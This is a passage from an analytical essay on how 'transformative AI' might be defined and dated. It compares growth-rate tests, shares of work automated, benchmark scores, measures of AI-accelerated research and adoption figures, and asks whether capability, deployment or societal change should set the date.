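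Davidson also looked at a survey of experts on long-run growth. All of them thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. But they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, and nobody had prompted them to consider advanced AI or the acceleration of growth over earlier millennia. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too. His later work seems to have stressed how much has to go right for automated AI research to cause explosive growth. In its literature review, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the conditions he found as "demanding".

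### Doublings and productivity

Paul Christiano, one of the advisers whose discussions with Cotra led to her report, had proposed another growth test in 2018 to distinguish a slow transition from a fast one. The transition is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires average growth of about 19% a year, slightly below Cotra's range, and a one-year doubling requires 100%.

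Anyone with reliable output figures could apply this test without imagining an economy that had adopted AI everywhere. It also gives a risk analyst two boundaries instead of one, so a danger could fall before the four-year doubling, between the two doublings, or after the one-year doubling. However, no one can confirm the four-year doubling until the four years are over, and Kokotajlo argued that a catastrophe might come before growth had accelerated at all. The test also doesn't account for the cause of growth, even though an economy rebuilding after a disaster that had destroyed half its output could double quickly without AI.

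Economists have more recently proposed a much lower threshold. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out questions for economists about AI's effects on growth, work and power. According to a blog post summarising the agenda (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), it defines transformative AI as AI that increases growth in total factor productivity "by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages". Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it, so it rises when people find better ways to use the same workers and machines.

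An early draft of the agenda was more cautious. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) doubted that any one indicator would have a sharp boundary for transformative AI, and mentioned 30% output growth as one of several markers that others had suggested.

Suppose that total factor productivity has historically grown by 1% a year, and that the definition requires it to grow three to five times as fast, or 3% to 5%. In the standard textbook model, if a third of income goes to the owners of capital, output per worker eventually grows one and a half times as fast as total factor productivity, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. Output per worker would then grow by 4.5% to 7.5% a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but far below 30%.

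| Measure | Threshold | Time for output to double | What someone has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's test | Growth of 20% to 30% a year if all profitable uses went ahead | 2.6 to 3.8 years | How a hypothetical economy would grow |
| Davidson's explosive growth | Actual growth above 30% a year | Under 2.6 years | World output |
| Christiano's doublings | A four-year doubling, then a one-year doubling | 4 years, then 1 | World output over several years |
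| Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition | Productivity growth 3 to 5 times the historical average | About 10 to 16 years per worker, in the example above | Total factor productivity, its past average and AI's part in the change |

The productivity definition does not set an exact threshold. It gives a range, so growth at four times the average meets the lower figure but not the higher one. "The historical averages" depend on the country and the period. Read literally, "increases by 3 to 5 times" could also mean that growth must reach four to six times the average.

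Another choice is which economy to measure. Growth would presumably accelerate in a few countries first, and Kokotajlo agreed with a critic that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a later review of the arguments, likewise considers growth about ten times as fast as in today's frontier economies. If a country with a quarter of world output suddenly started growing by 30% a year while everywhere else continued at 3%, world growth would at first be just under 10%. It would take about seven years to reach 20%, as the country's share of world output rose. If a pandemic occurred in the fifth year, the transformation would already have happened according to the country's growth rate, but not according to the world's.

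### Vinding's objections

In 2021, Karnofsky forecast a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Magnus Vinding, a writer on ethics and the long-term future, replied that the definitions behind these numbers were too vague for anyone to check the forecast.

Vinding began with the comparison to the industrial revolution. Between 1760 and 1840, the world economy nearly tripled. Between 1940 and 2020, it grew about thirtyfold. The later period also saw the fall of the Soviet Union, the rise of China, and the founding of the United Nations and the European Union. He suggested it was therefore plausible that the age of the computer had changed the world at least as profoundly as the industrial revolution did, and that existing software had "precipitated" the change.

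This is a good objection to Karnofsky's rough definition, which doesn't specify what has to be comparable, but a much weaker one to Cotra's. Thirtyfold growth over eighty years averages 4.3% a year, and a near-tripling averages a little under 1.4%, so the world economy grew about three times as fast in the computer age, not ten times. World growth had also passed 3% in the early twentieth century, before electronic computers existed. The industrial revolution was unusual for its lasting rise in the growth rate, though growth was still slow by later standards. Vinding's figures show that total growth over a chosen period is a poor measure of transformation, which is a reason to prefer a test of acceleration.

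Vinding also doubted that anyone could attribute growth to software specifically. The economy could not have grown as much since 1940 without software, but software was one cause among many. He asked whether software would count as transformative if growth became ten times as fast while software's share of the economy stayed the same.

That problem affects any definition that requires AI to *cause* the growth, but it is more serious for a low threshold. If the world economy grew by 30% a year soon after companies had automated most work, few people would look for another explanation. A rise in productivity growth from 1% to 3% could have several explanations, such as cheaper energy or better management. Total factor productivity is particularly unhelpful for identifying the cause, because economists calculate it as whatever growth remains after they have accounted for labour and capital,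 regardless of what produced it.

Vinding considered it more important that the world could change profoundly while growth stayed the same or fell. He wrote that the economy might grow by only 1% a year for another 150 years and people could still end up with the kind of AI that worries them most, including AI that shifts or locks in society's values. The economy would then be about four and a half times its present size, but no year would have come close to meeting a growth test. A government that used AI to make its rule permanent might even slow growth. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, also held that AI could revolutionise the world without explosive growth, although his concern was economic forecasts rather than the loss of good values.

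Karnofsky agreed that "transformative AI" was vague and said he could not simply hand the term to professional forecasters. But he thought it referred to something important, and he had not seen a better way to describe it. He liked Cotra's definition and noted that its footnote allowed for AI that was transformative without affecting growth as the definition described. He thought most people could get a pretty good idea of what the term meant.

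Vinding did not think they could. He considered "transformative AI" little clearer than "advanced AI" or "powerful AI". He asked why a concept unsuitable for forecasters should be used to forecast the year such AI arrives, and suggested that Karnofsky could at least have mentioned the problem when giving his probabilities.

Karnofsky's reply reasonably defends the term as a way to draw attention to a very large change, but it doesn't answer Vinding's question about dates. Two people who share a "pretty good idea" of transformative AI may still date it decades apart. The footnote makes Cotra's definition more accurate but harder to use, because it allows for transformation without rapid growth. Although 30% growth would still be strong evidence that AI had become transformative, 3% growth would not rule this out.

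### World growth in 2026

None of the tests based on observed growth is close to being met. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast in December that world output would grow by 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). A tenfold acceleration from 3.2% would mean growth of 32%. In July, the International Monetary Fund similarly forecast growth of 3.0% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after an average of 3.5% in 2024 and 2025, according to Nukta's *Middle East war offsets AI gains as IMF sees slower global growth*.

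AI is already affecting growth figures, partly because companies are spending so much to build it. According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026), AI-driven demand is lifting the economies of countries that supply the technology. The OECD also credits the AI investment boom with raising growth. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside it later makes anyone more productive.

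The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. If the full 0.6 points were added to world growth of 3.3%, output would double in about 18 years instead of 21. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) reports a lower estimate from 2024, in which the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. He based this on the technology of the time and did not allow for further improvement in AI's abilities, so it is weak evidence about the systems of 2026 or later.

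The best evidence for a larger effect comes from the United States. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the 2025 research agenda, estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its ten-year average, and saw an effect of AI in the figures. *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, published by The Decoder, explains that the estimate combines strong output growth with a downward revision of about 403,000 jobs, so fewer people appeared to have produced more. The article also cautions that the data are noisy and that spending on AI infrastructure might account for the growth in output.

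Even if AI caused the whole increase, it would not meet the definition in Brynjolfsson's own research agenda, which requires productivity growth of at least three times the average. Growth had not quite doubled. The 2.7% also appears to be growth in labour productivity, or output per hour of work. RAND, an American research institute, explains that labour productivity can rise because workers are more skilled, because they have more capital, or because total factor productivity has improved. A surge of investment in data centres could therefore raise labour productivity through capital alone.

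Official statistics may miss some of what AI does. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on how measures of output leave out free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. If a free AI tutor replaces a paid one, measured output can fall even though the student learns as much. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's report, Korinek raised a more basic concern about using an "anthropocentric" measure, one centred on humans, for transformative AI. An economy in which machines produced mainly for other machines might grow very fast in ways that a measure of goods for people would miss. But free tutoring and similar benefits would have to be enormous to hide the difference between 3% and 30% growth.

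The same figures are weaker evidence that AI has not met Cotra's conditional test. The OECD found that fewer than 10% of people use AI every day at work, and that most firms that have adopted it have not yet reorganised their business around it. Low growth in 2026 might therefore reflect how little people use AI rather than how much it could do. The OECD estimates that wider and more intensive use could add 0.6 percentage points to growth, about a fiftieth of the extra growth Cotra's test requires. This suggests that current systems fall far short, but the estimate covers what businesses might gain over the next few years, whereas Cotra's test concerns what would happen if they used AI wherever it was profitable. An analyst who dates risks by observed growth can place 2026 before transformative AI with some confidence, while one who uses Cotra's test has to defend a model of how the economy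 would grow with that much AI use.

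## Can jobs, tasks or automated research serve as the test instead?

Economic growth is a late and indirect sign of what AI is doing. Analysts can more directly measure the paid work AI has taken over, the tasks it can complete, or how much it speeds up research. Any of these measures could supply a numerical threshold, but in late 2026 transformative AI appears much closer by some of them than by others.

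### Work replaced

*Forecasting Transformative AI* set its threshold at AI replacing people in half of economically useful work. Ross Gruetzemacher and two colleagues ran the paper's survey at three AI conferences in 2018, and 164 people completed it. The questions were about "human tasks", meaning all the different tasks people are currently paid to do, and never mentioned "transformative AI". The median respondent thought AI could feasibly do 21.5% of these tasks in 2018, and expected the figure to reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

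The definition requires AI to have replaced people, but the questions were about what AI would be able to do. Respondents therefore forecast an earlier event than the one the survey defined.

Counting tasks also gives a different result from counting jobs. AI might be able to do half of a lawyer's typical work and still not replace the lawyer. If it could do slightly more than half of the tasks in every occupation, it would pass a 50% test for tasks but couldn't do any whole job. AI can meet Karnofsky's condition about the work of 2016 by being able to do the work that accounted for either most full-time jobs or more than half of total wages, so this AI might meet it on wages but not on jobs.

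Forecasters expect AI to outperform people at all tasks much sooner than at all jobs. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, the median forecast was 45 years for human-level machine intelligence and 120 years for AI that could outperform people at all jobs, although the survey's designers had meant the two questions to be logically equivalent. The gap remained in the 2023 survey. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give its medians as 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They explain that the later event requires economic deployment as well as capability. But if the 2016 questions were equivalent, much of the gap might come from how people think about the words "task" and "job".

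### The base-year problem

Any test based on a share of work has to specify which year's work to count, because people move into new occupations when machines take over the old ones.

Suppose that each year after 2020, AI takes over another 2.5% of the work people did in 2020, and everyone it displaces finds an equal amount of new work that AI cannot do. By 2040, AI does half of the 2020 work. But total work has grown from 100 units to 150, of which AI does 50, so it does only a third of current work. It doesn't reach half of current work until 2060, when it does everything people did in 2020. A 50% test is therefore met in 2040 if it measures the share of 2020 work, but not until 2060 if it measures the share of current work.

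Another measure, whether AI can do the tasks that people are still paid to do, would never be met if employers handed each task to AI as soon as AI could do it. The survey's phrase "currently paid to do" causes no trouble in a questionnaire that people answer once, but if someone repeated the survey every year, the tasks that AI had completely taken over would drop off the list.

Prices cause a similar problem. If AI does for $1 a task that people used to be paid $100 to do, the task counts for $100 when weighted by old wages but only $1 when weighted by current spending. AI could take over a large part of the economy's work and still account for a small part of its spending.

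Karnofsky avoided these problems by fixing the base year at 2016. History offers some support for that choice. Most American workers farmed in 1800, and fewer than 2% do now. Measured against the jobs of 1800, machines replaced most human work, which is a large part of what people mean by the industrial revolution. A list of jobs updated every year would not have shown that change. But a fixed list becomes harder to use as it ages, because once employers stop hiring people for an old job, there is no current wage to compare with the price of AI.

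AI is far from replacing people in half of all work in 2026, since the OECD found that fewer than 10% of people use it every day at work. It is less certain how much work AI *could* replace. A straight line between the 2018 respondents' forecasts for 2023 and 2028 gives 52% of tasks in 2026, but those respondents were conference attendees making predictions eight years ago. Most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 involved physical work, such as farming, building, driving or caring for people, so AI that works only on a computer could not meet Karnofsky's condition if we count jobs. It might come closer if we count wages, because office workers in rich countries earn a disproportionate share of them.

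### Tasks completed

Researchers can give AI work and check the results instead of asking experts what it could do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to 240 freelance projects that professionals had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, data analysis, game development and video animation. An AI agent, a system that can carry out a series of steps by itself, receives the same assignment as the professional. Evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good. The agent's score is the percentage of projects on which it succeeds.

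In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. It reported scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mazeika and colleagues did not propose a score at which AI becomes transformative, but if an analyst chose 50%, AI could plausibly reach it within months.

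That would not mean AI could do half of the economy's work. The index covers only remote work. If remote work were a third of all work and the projects represented it perfectly, 41.3% of the projects would correspond to about 14% of all work. The projects probably do not represent it perfectly, because a freelance project usually has a clear assignment and a finished product, while many office jobs consist largely of deciding what needs doing, persuading colleagues and remembering past problems. The score also gives a quick project the same weight as one that takes weeks.

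In another respect, the index may understate what AI can do. An agent that completes 90% of an animation but gets the ending wrong fails the project, even though a professional could fix the ending and save most of the time the job would normally take. The base-year problem applies here too. If clients start using AI for the simpler projects and hire freelancers only for the rest, scores on the original 240 projects could approach 100% while freelancers still had plenty of work.

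A test can also leave out paid work. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. They test AI on ten abilities, using the kinds of tasks that psychologists use to measure human abilities. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored just under 60%.

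Adding up the abilities can hide a serious weakness. GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten, and a system that scored 90% overall might have no long-term memory, which would make it a poor replacement for most employees. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results instead of adding them, so one very low result sharply lowers the overall score. On general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four subjects and zero in culture, which gave it an ordinary average of 80 and a geometric mean of 6.3. The choice of average could therefore make a difference of years to when AI passes a threshold, unless the threshold is 100%, where the two agree.

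The score measures only ability, so even 100% would be evidence that a transformation was possible, not that one had begun. A much narrower AI might also transform the world despite a low score.

### Automated research

Karnofsky's idea of PASTA, AI that automates science and technology, makes automated research the test. AI companies have published a lot of evidence about this in 2026, nearly all of it on research into AI itself.

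In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. But people still set the priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

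In a further report in November, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

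OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If agents always succeeded at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 5% to about 43% would double the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The tasks probably got harder, though, since OpenAI had reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, so the agents may have improved by more than the figures suggest. A rule such as "AI completes half of the research tasks it receives" would therefore depend partly on what researchers chose to delegate.

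The base-year problem also appears inside AI companies. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AI changes which work a company does. Sarma and colleagues suggest that policymakers rethink their longer timelines if more than half of AI research becomes substantially automated. Without a fixed list of research tasks, officials could disagree about whether AI had reached that threshold.

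### How much faster is research?

The pace of progress can be measured without dividing research into tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

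The main measure is an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole analysis.

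Doubling the pace of progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress, and the contribution from computing power stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, tripling the pace at which methods improve with the same computing power requires nine times as much labour.

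Cotra estimates that the necessary increase in labour was four to nine times at first and is perhaps ten times by now, because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. But the necessary increase is very sensitive to the assumed speed-up in overall progress. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation has methods improving 1.8 times as fast, which requires a little over three times as much labour.

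"AI has made research three times as fast" could therefore refer to labour, methods or overall progress, and it would imply a much larger change if it meant overall progress. The amount of code produced is a poor measure of any of these. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, pointed out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa calculated that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive, though some colleagues disagreed with the assumptions behind that figure.

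### One rule with two dates

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for automated research that the company can reach in two ways, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The first is to build a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for progress to become twice as fast as both what it would be without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without such help. For the second, AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

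A rule based on the pace of research can detect a change that a rule based on replacing researchers would miss. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The report also relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence.

The policy applies when Anthropic observes or expects the doubling. On 10 November 2026, the company announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about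 a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Others would choose an earlier date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was then 1.97 times as fast, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. On 6 November, Cotra thought it had been crossed, based on METR's findings about the previous year.

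Suppose someone had stolen an AI model in September 2026. An analyst who counted observed progress and agreed with METR's less favoured reading could place the theft after the threshold. Under Anthropic's announcement, the theft would come before it. Allowing expectations makes sense in a safety policy because benchmark results show how fast research was going some months ago, and a company that waits for them may act too late. But a reference point for dating risks needs a single rule, and an expectation is a poor basis for one because it can turn out wrong. If Anthropic's progress slowed in 2027, the company would have met its threshold in November 2026 without the doubling ever taking place.

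### Writing a rule that strangers can apply

Forecasting sites have to settle such matters in advance. Metaculus, where people predict future events and receive scores for accuracy, gives each question resolution criteria, which specify what must happen for the answer to be yes. Karnofsky said that "transformative AI" was too vague to give to professional forecasters, and Metaculus's questions about general AI show how much detail has to be added.

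One question is about "weakly general" AI. It requires a single system that can pass a certain kind of Turing test, in which a judge tries to distinguish it from a person by conversation. The system must also resolve ambiguous pronouns correctly at least 90% of the time, score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn to explore every room in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. A question about stronger AI also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

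These rules let people agree on a date, but the date may have little to do with the original idea. To exclude memorisation, the weaker question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, but a model trained on most of the internet could fail this condition and still be an excellent mathematician. Under the stronger question, an AI that had automated nearly all science would not count until it, or a robot it controlled, could build the car. A system could also meet every condition on either list and leave the economy almost unchanged.

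Tests also become outdated. Sarma and colleagues found that AI often reaches the top of leading benchmarks within two years of their release, and that a benchmark becomes less informative as developers work to improve their results on it. Forecasters answering a question based on the hardest tests of 2020 may be dating an event that nobody in 2026 considers important. According to the same report, forecasts on Metaculus's general AI questions moved from about 50 years away to about five. Some of that change must reflect faster progress, but only towards the conditions set in those questions.

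A rule for research automation would have to be just as specific. A rule such as "Progress at Anthropic has doubled" doesn't specify whether to use 1.9, 1.4 or another of METR's estimates. Someone writing a forecasting question would need to name the index, the baseline years, the models to include and who does the calculation. They would also depend on the company continuing to publish the data.

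### Which tests has AI passed?

| Test | Threshold | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work replaced | AI has replaced people in half of useful work | Far off |
| Work of 2016 | AI could do most jobs, or work earning over half of wages, at similar cost | Far off for jobs, possibly closer for wages |
| Remote Labor Index | None set; 50% for illustration | Close, at 41.3% |
| AGI score | 100% | GPT-5 was just under 60% in 2025; newer models are stronger |
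| Research intern | AI does well-defined research tasks under human direction | Passed in September |
| Doubled progress at Anthropic | Twice the baseline, observed or expected | Passed on expectation; about at the threshold on METR's estimate |
| Full research automation | AI does essentially all the human work of science and technology | Not passed |

The tests AI has passed are about research inside AI companies, and the one it is furthest from passing is about work throughout the economy. One would expect roughly this order if AI transforms research before everything else, but the order also reflects how demanding the thresholds are. An intern who needs direction is a much lower standard than PASTA. According to Anthropic's assessment, Claude Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing even Anthropic's own researchers, who work at only one company in one field.

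The Remote Labor Index is the hardest to classify. Its score rose by almost 39 percentage points in thirteen months, so an analyst who sets the threshold at 50% may soon have to change its status from "close" to "passed". The effects on employment could take years longer, because clients still have to decide to use the agents and reorganise their work around them. Only one threshold in the table, the replacement of half of useful work, requires any of these changes to have happened.

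## Which moment sets the date: when the AI exists, when it is used, or when society has changed?

People who agree on a definition of transformative AI, and on how to test for it, can still give different dates for its arrival. An AI system exists before many people use it, and they may use it for years before society changes much. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish three moments:

- capability: a system with the necessary ability exists, probably inside the company that developed it
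- deployment: widely used products or ways of working include that ability
- transformation: AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or the balance of power between countries on a significant scale

Computer scientists usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast economic change. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

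Each moment is hard to observe. A company may keep a new system secret, and a system that performs particular tasks in laboratory tests may still be unable to run a research programme in the real world. Deployment is more visible, but it happens gradually and has no obvious threshold. Transformation eventually shows up in public statistics, though perhaps only after several years. Some analysts instead use the amount of computing power used to train a system. Officials can observe that more easily, but the same amount can produce systems of very different ability.

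In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing the moment to suit the decision. They argue that safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while policies on jobs and education can wait for economic effects. Language models drafted most of the report, with researchers directing and checking the work, so its factual claims need more caution than this distinction does.

### Where the definitions put the date

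Karnofsky roughly defines transformative AI as AI that "precipitates" a transition. The transition may come decades after the AI that causes it, and the definition does not specify which of the two to date.

His detailed definition uses both. Under the jobs condition, the date is when AI "capable of" the work exists. The science condition also depends on which technology "ultimately becomes widely credited" with a transition, so an analyst might have to wait a generation to find out whether a risk came before or after transformative AI.

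Other definitions are more consistent. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* quotes one from Epoch AI, under which AI is transformative if it would bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution "if deployed widely". This clearly sets the date at when the AI exists rather than when society has changed. But like Cotra's growth test, it requires judging what would happen if people adopted the system widely.

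Davidson tried to make that judgement easier in a later report, published by Open Philanthropy in 2023. Under its definition, AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. An AI that could replace a hospital's administrators only after five years of reorganisation would not yet qualify.

The report also distinguishes performing a task from automating it. AI can readily automate a task only if there is enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who does it. Suppose a company builds an AI as good as any human scientist, but the world has enough chips for only a thousand copies. AI could not replace the world's scientists until manufacturers made many more chips or developers reduced the computing power each copy needed.

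Davidson's model gives a median of about three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. This is a forecast of AI's abilities. It leaves out delays between developing AI and deploying it, so the economy could take much longer to change.

The date at which an impact becomes "locked in", as Muehlhauser put it, could fall anywhere between when the AI exists and when society has changed. It appeals to risk analysts because it marks when people can no longer easily prevent the change. It is also especially hard to check, because it depends on what would have happened under other circumstances. Even after a transition, historians could still argue over whether a war, a ban or a chip shortage ten years earlier would have stopped it.

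### When did the industrial revolution begin?

The industrial revolution shows how far apart these dates can be. It is usually dated from about 1760, but Kokotajlo points out in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Several other dates are defensible.

| Possible date | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 1712 | Thomas Newcomen's steam engine starts pumping water out of a mine |
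| About 1760 | The conventional start |
| 1810 | By this year, Muehlhauser suggests, the eventual impact may have been essentially guaranteed |
| About 1850 | World growth picks up |
| 1884 | Arnold Toynbee's lectures, which popularised the term "industrial revolution" in English, appear in print |

No single year stands out even in the growth figures. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his 2023 work, Davidson calculated that the doubling time of world output was 223 years in 1820, 83 years in 1870 and 33 years in 1913. These correspond to annual growth of roughly 0.3%, 0.8% and 2.1%. The doubling time fell by a factor of 2.7 between the first two dates and 2.5 between the last two, so someone looking for an unmistakable acceleration might have waited until the twentieth century.

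Growth was slow to respond partly because the new technologies were at first confined to a few industries. If new machinery makes one industry grow by 10% a year, but that industry is only 5% of the economy and the rest grows by 0.5%, total growth is just under 1%. The machines may already have transformed life in the towns where people use them, while national statistics show little change and world statistics almost none.

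The choice of date affects whether we label a danger as coming before or after the industrial revolution. Cholera, for example, first reached Britain in 1831. The epidemic came after the reference point if we use 1760, as the start of the revolution, or 1810, as the date by which its impact was locked in. Dating the revolution by world growth would put the epidemic before it, even though crowded industrial towns helped the disease spread.

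### How long might the delays last?

Electricity is the usual example of a slow transition. Sarma and colleagues report that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. The economic historian Paul David explained in a 1990 paper, which they cite, that owners had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit. Many had first used electric motors to turn the same shafts and belts that steam engines had driven. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could rearrange the factory floor.

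If AI followed the same pattern, a system that companies began using in 2030 would not have its full effect on productivity until sometime between 2050 and 2070. An analyst who dated transformative AI by its effects would count all the years in between as pre-transformation, even though people would have been using the AI throughout.

Growth might even fall at first. Commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who wrote that technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer required costly restructuring. Such a technology may therefore initially reduce output, productivity and employment. A test based on growth could be misleading just as deployment was beginning.

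There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Companies can distribute software over the internet almost instantly, without wiring factories or replacing machines. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. They also suggest that sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself. For example, it could rewrite a company's old software, train the staff and redesign the work it would take over.

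Davidson makes the related argument that society could change even faster than AI's abilities improve if more advanced systems are easier to adopt. A company might need to reorganise before it could benefit from an early system, but might add a later one much as it would hire a remote employee. But regulation or safety concerns could also keep advanced AI out of the economy and ease only gradually over many decades, in which case a sudden jump in capability would lead to a slow transformation.

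Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed about how much these delays matter. Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before people lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano argued that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. Kokotajlo found some of this argument helpful, but it did not significantly change his mind.

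If the delay between an AI's completion and its economic effects shrinks quickly enough, a later system could transform the economy before an earlier one does. Suppose a developer finishes an AI in 2030 that could transform the economy after fifteen years of reorganisation. In 2035, another developer finishes a better system that needs only three years, and it transforms the economy by 2038. Epoch AI's wording gives a date of 2030, because the first system would have transformed the economy if people had deployed it widely. But people looking back would probably credit the 2035 system.

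### How widely do people use AI?

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that this share rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports that it reached 18.8% in the second quarter (*微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026).

Whether AI is "widely deployed" by these figures depends on the threshold. The global share had passed 15% by the second half of 2025. If it kept rising by one percentage point a quarter, it would reach 50% in 2034. Two analysts who agree that deployment sets the date and use the same data could therefore still disagree by about nine years.

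The estimates are also incomplete, and the true number of users could be considerably higher. *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (Our World in Data, 2026) includes selected websites and apps but leaves out AI features inside other software, such as office programs and business systems. Data are limited for Russia, Iran and parts of China, and some countries without enough data are given a regional average.

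However, the measure does not show how much people rely on AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as a programmer who uses AI agents all day. The share of working hours in which people use AI would be a better guide to its economic effects. Wladawsky-Berger reports that a panel of experts expected this share to reach 18% in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. If deployment meant that AI assisted with half of all working hours, that forecast would put it well after 2030.

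### A gap of 69 years

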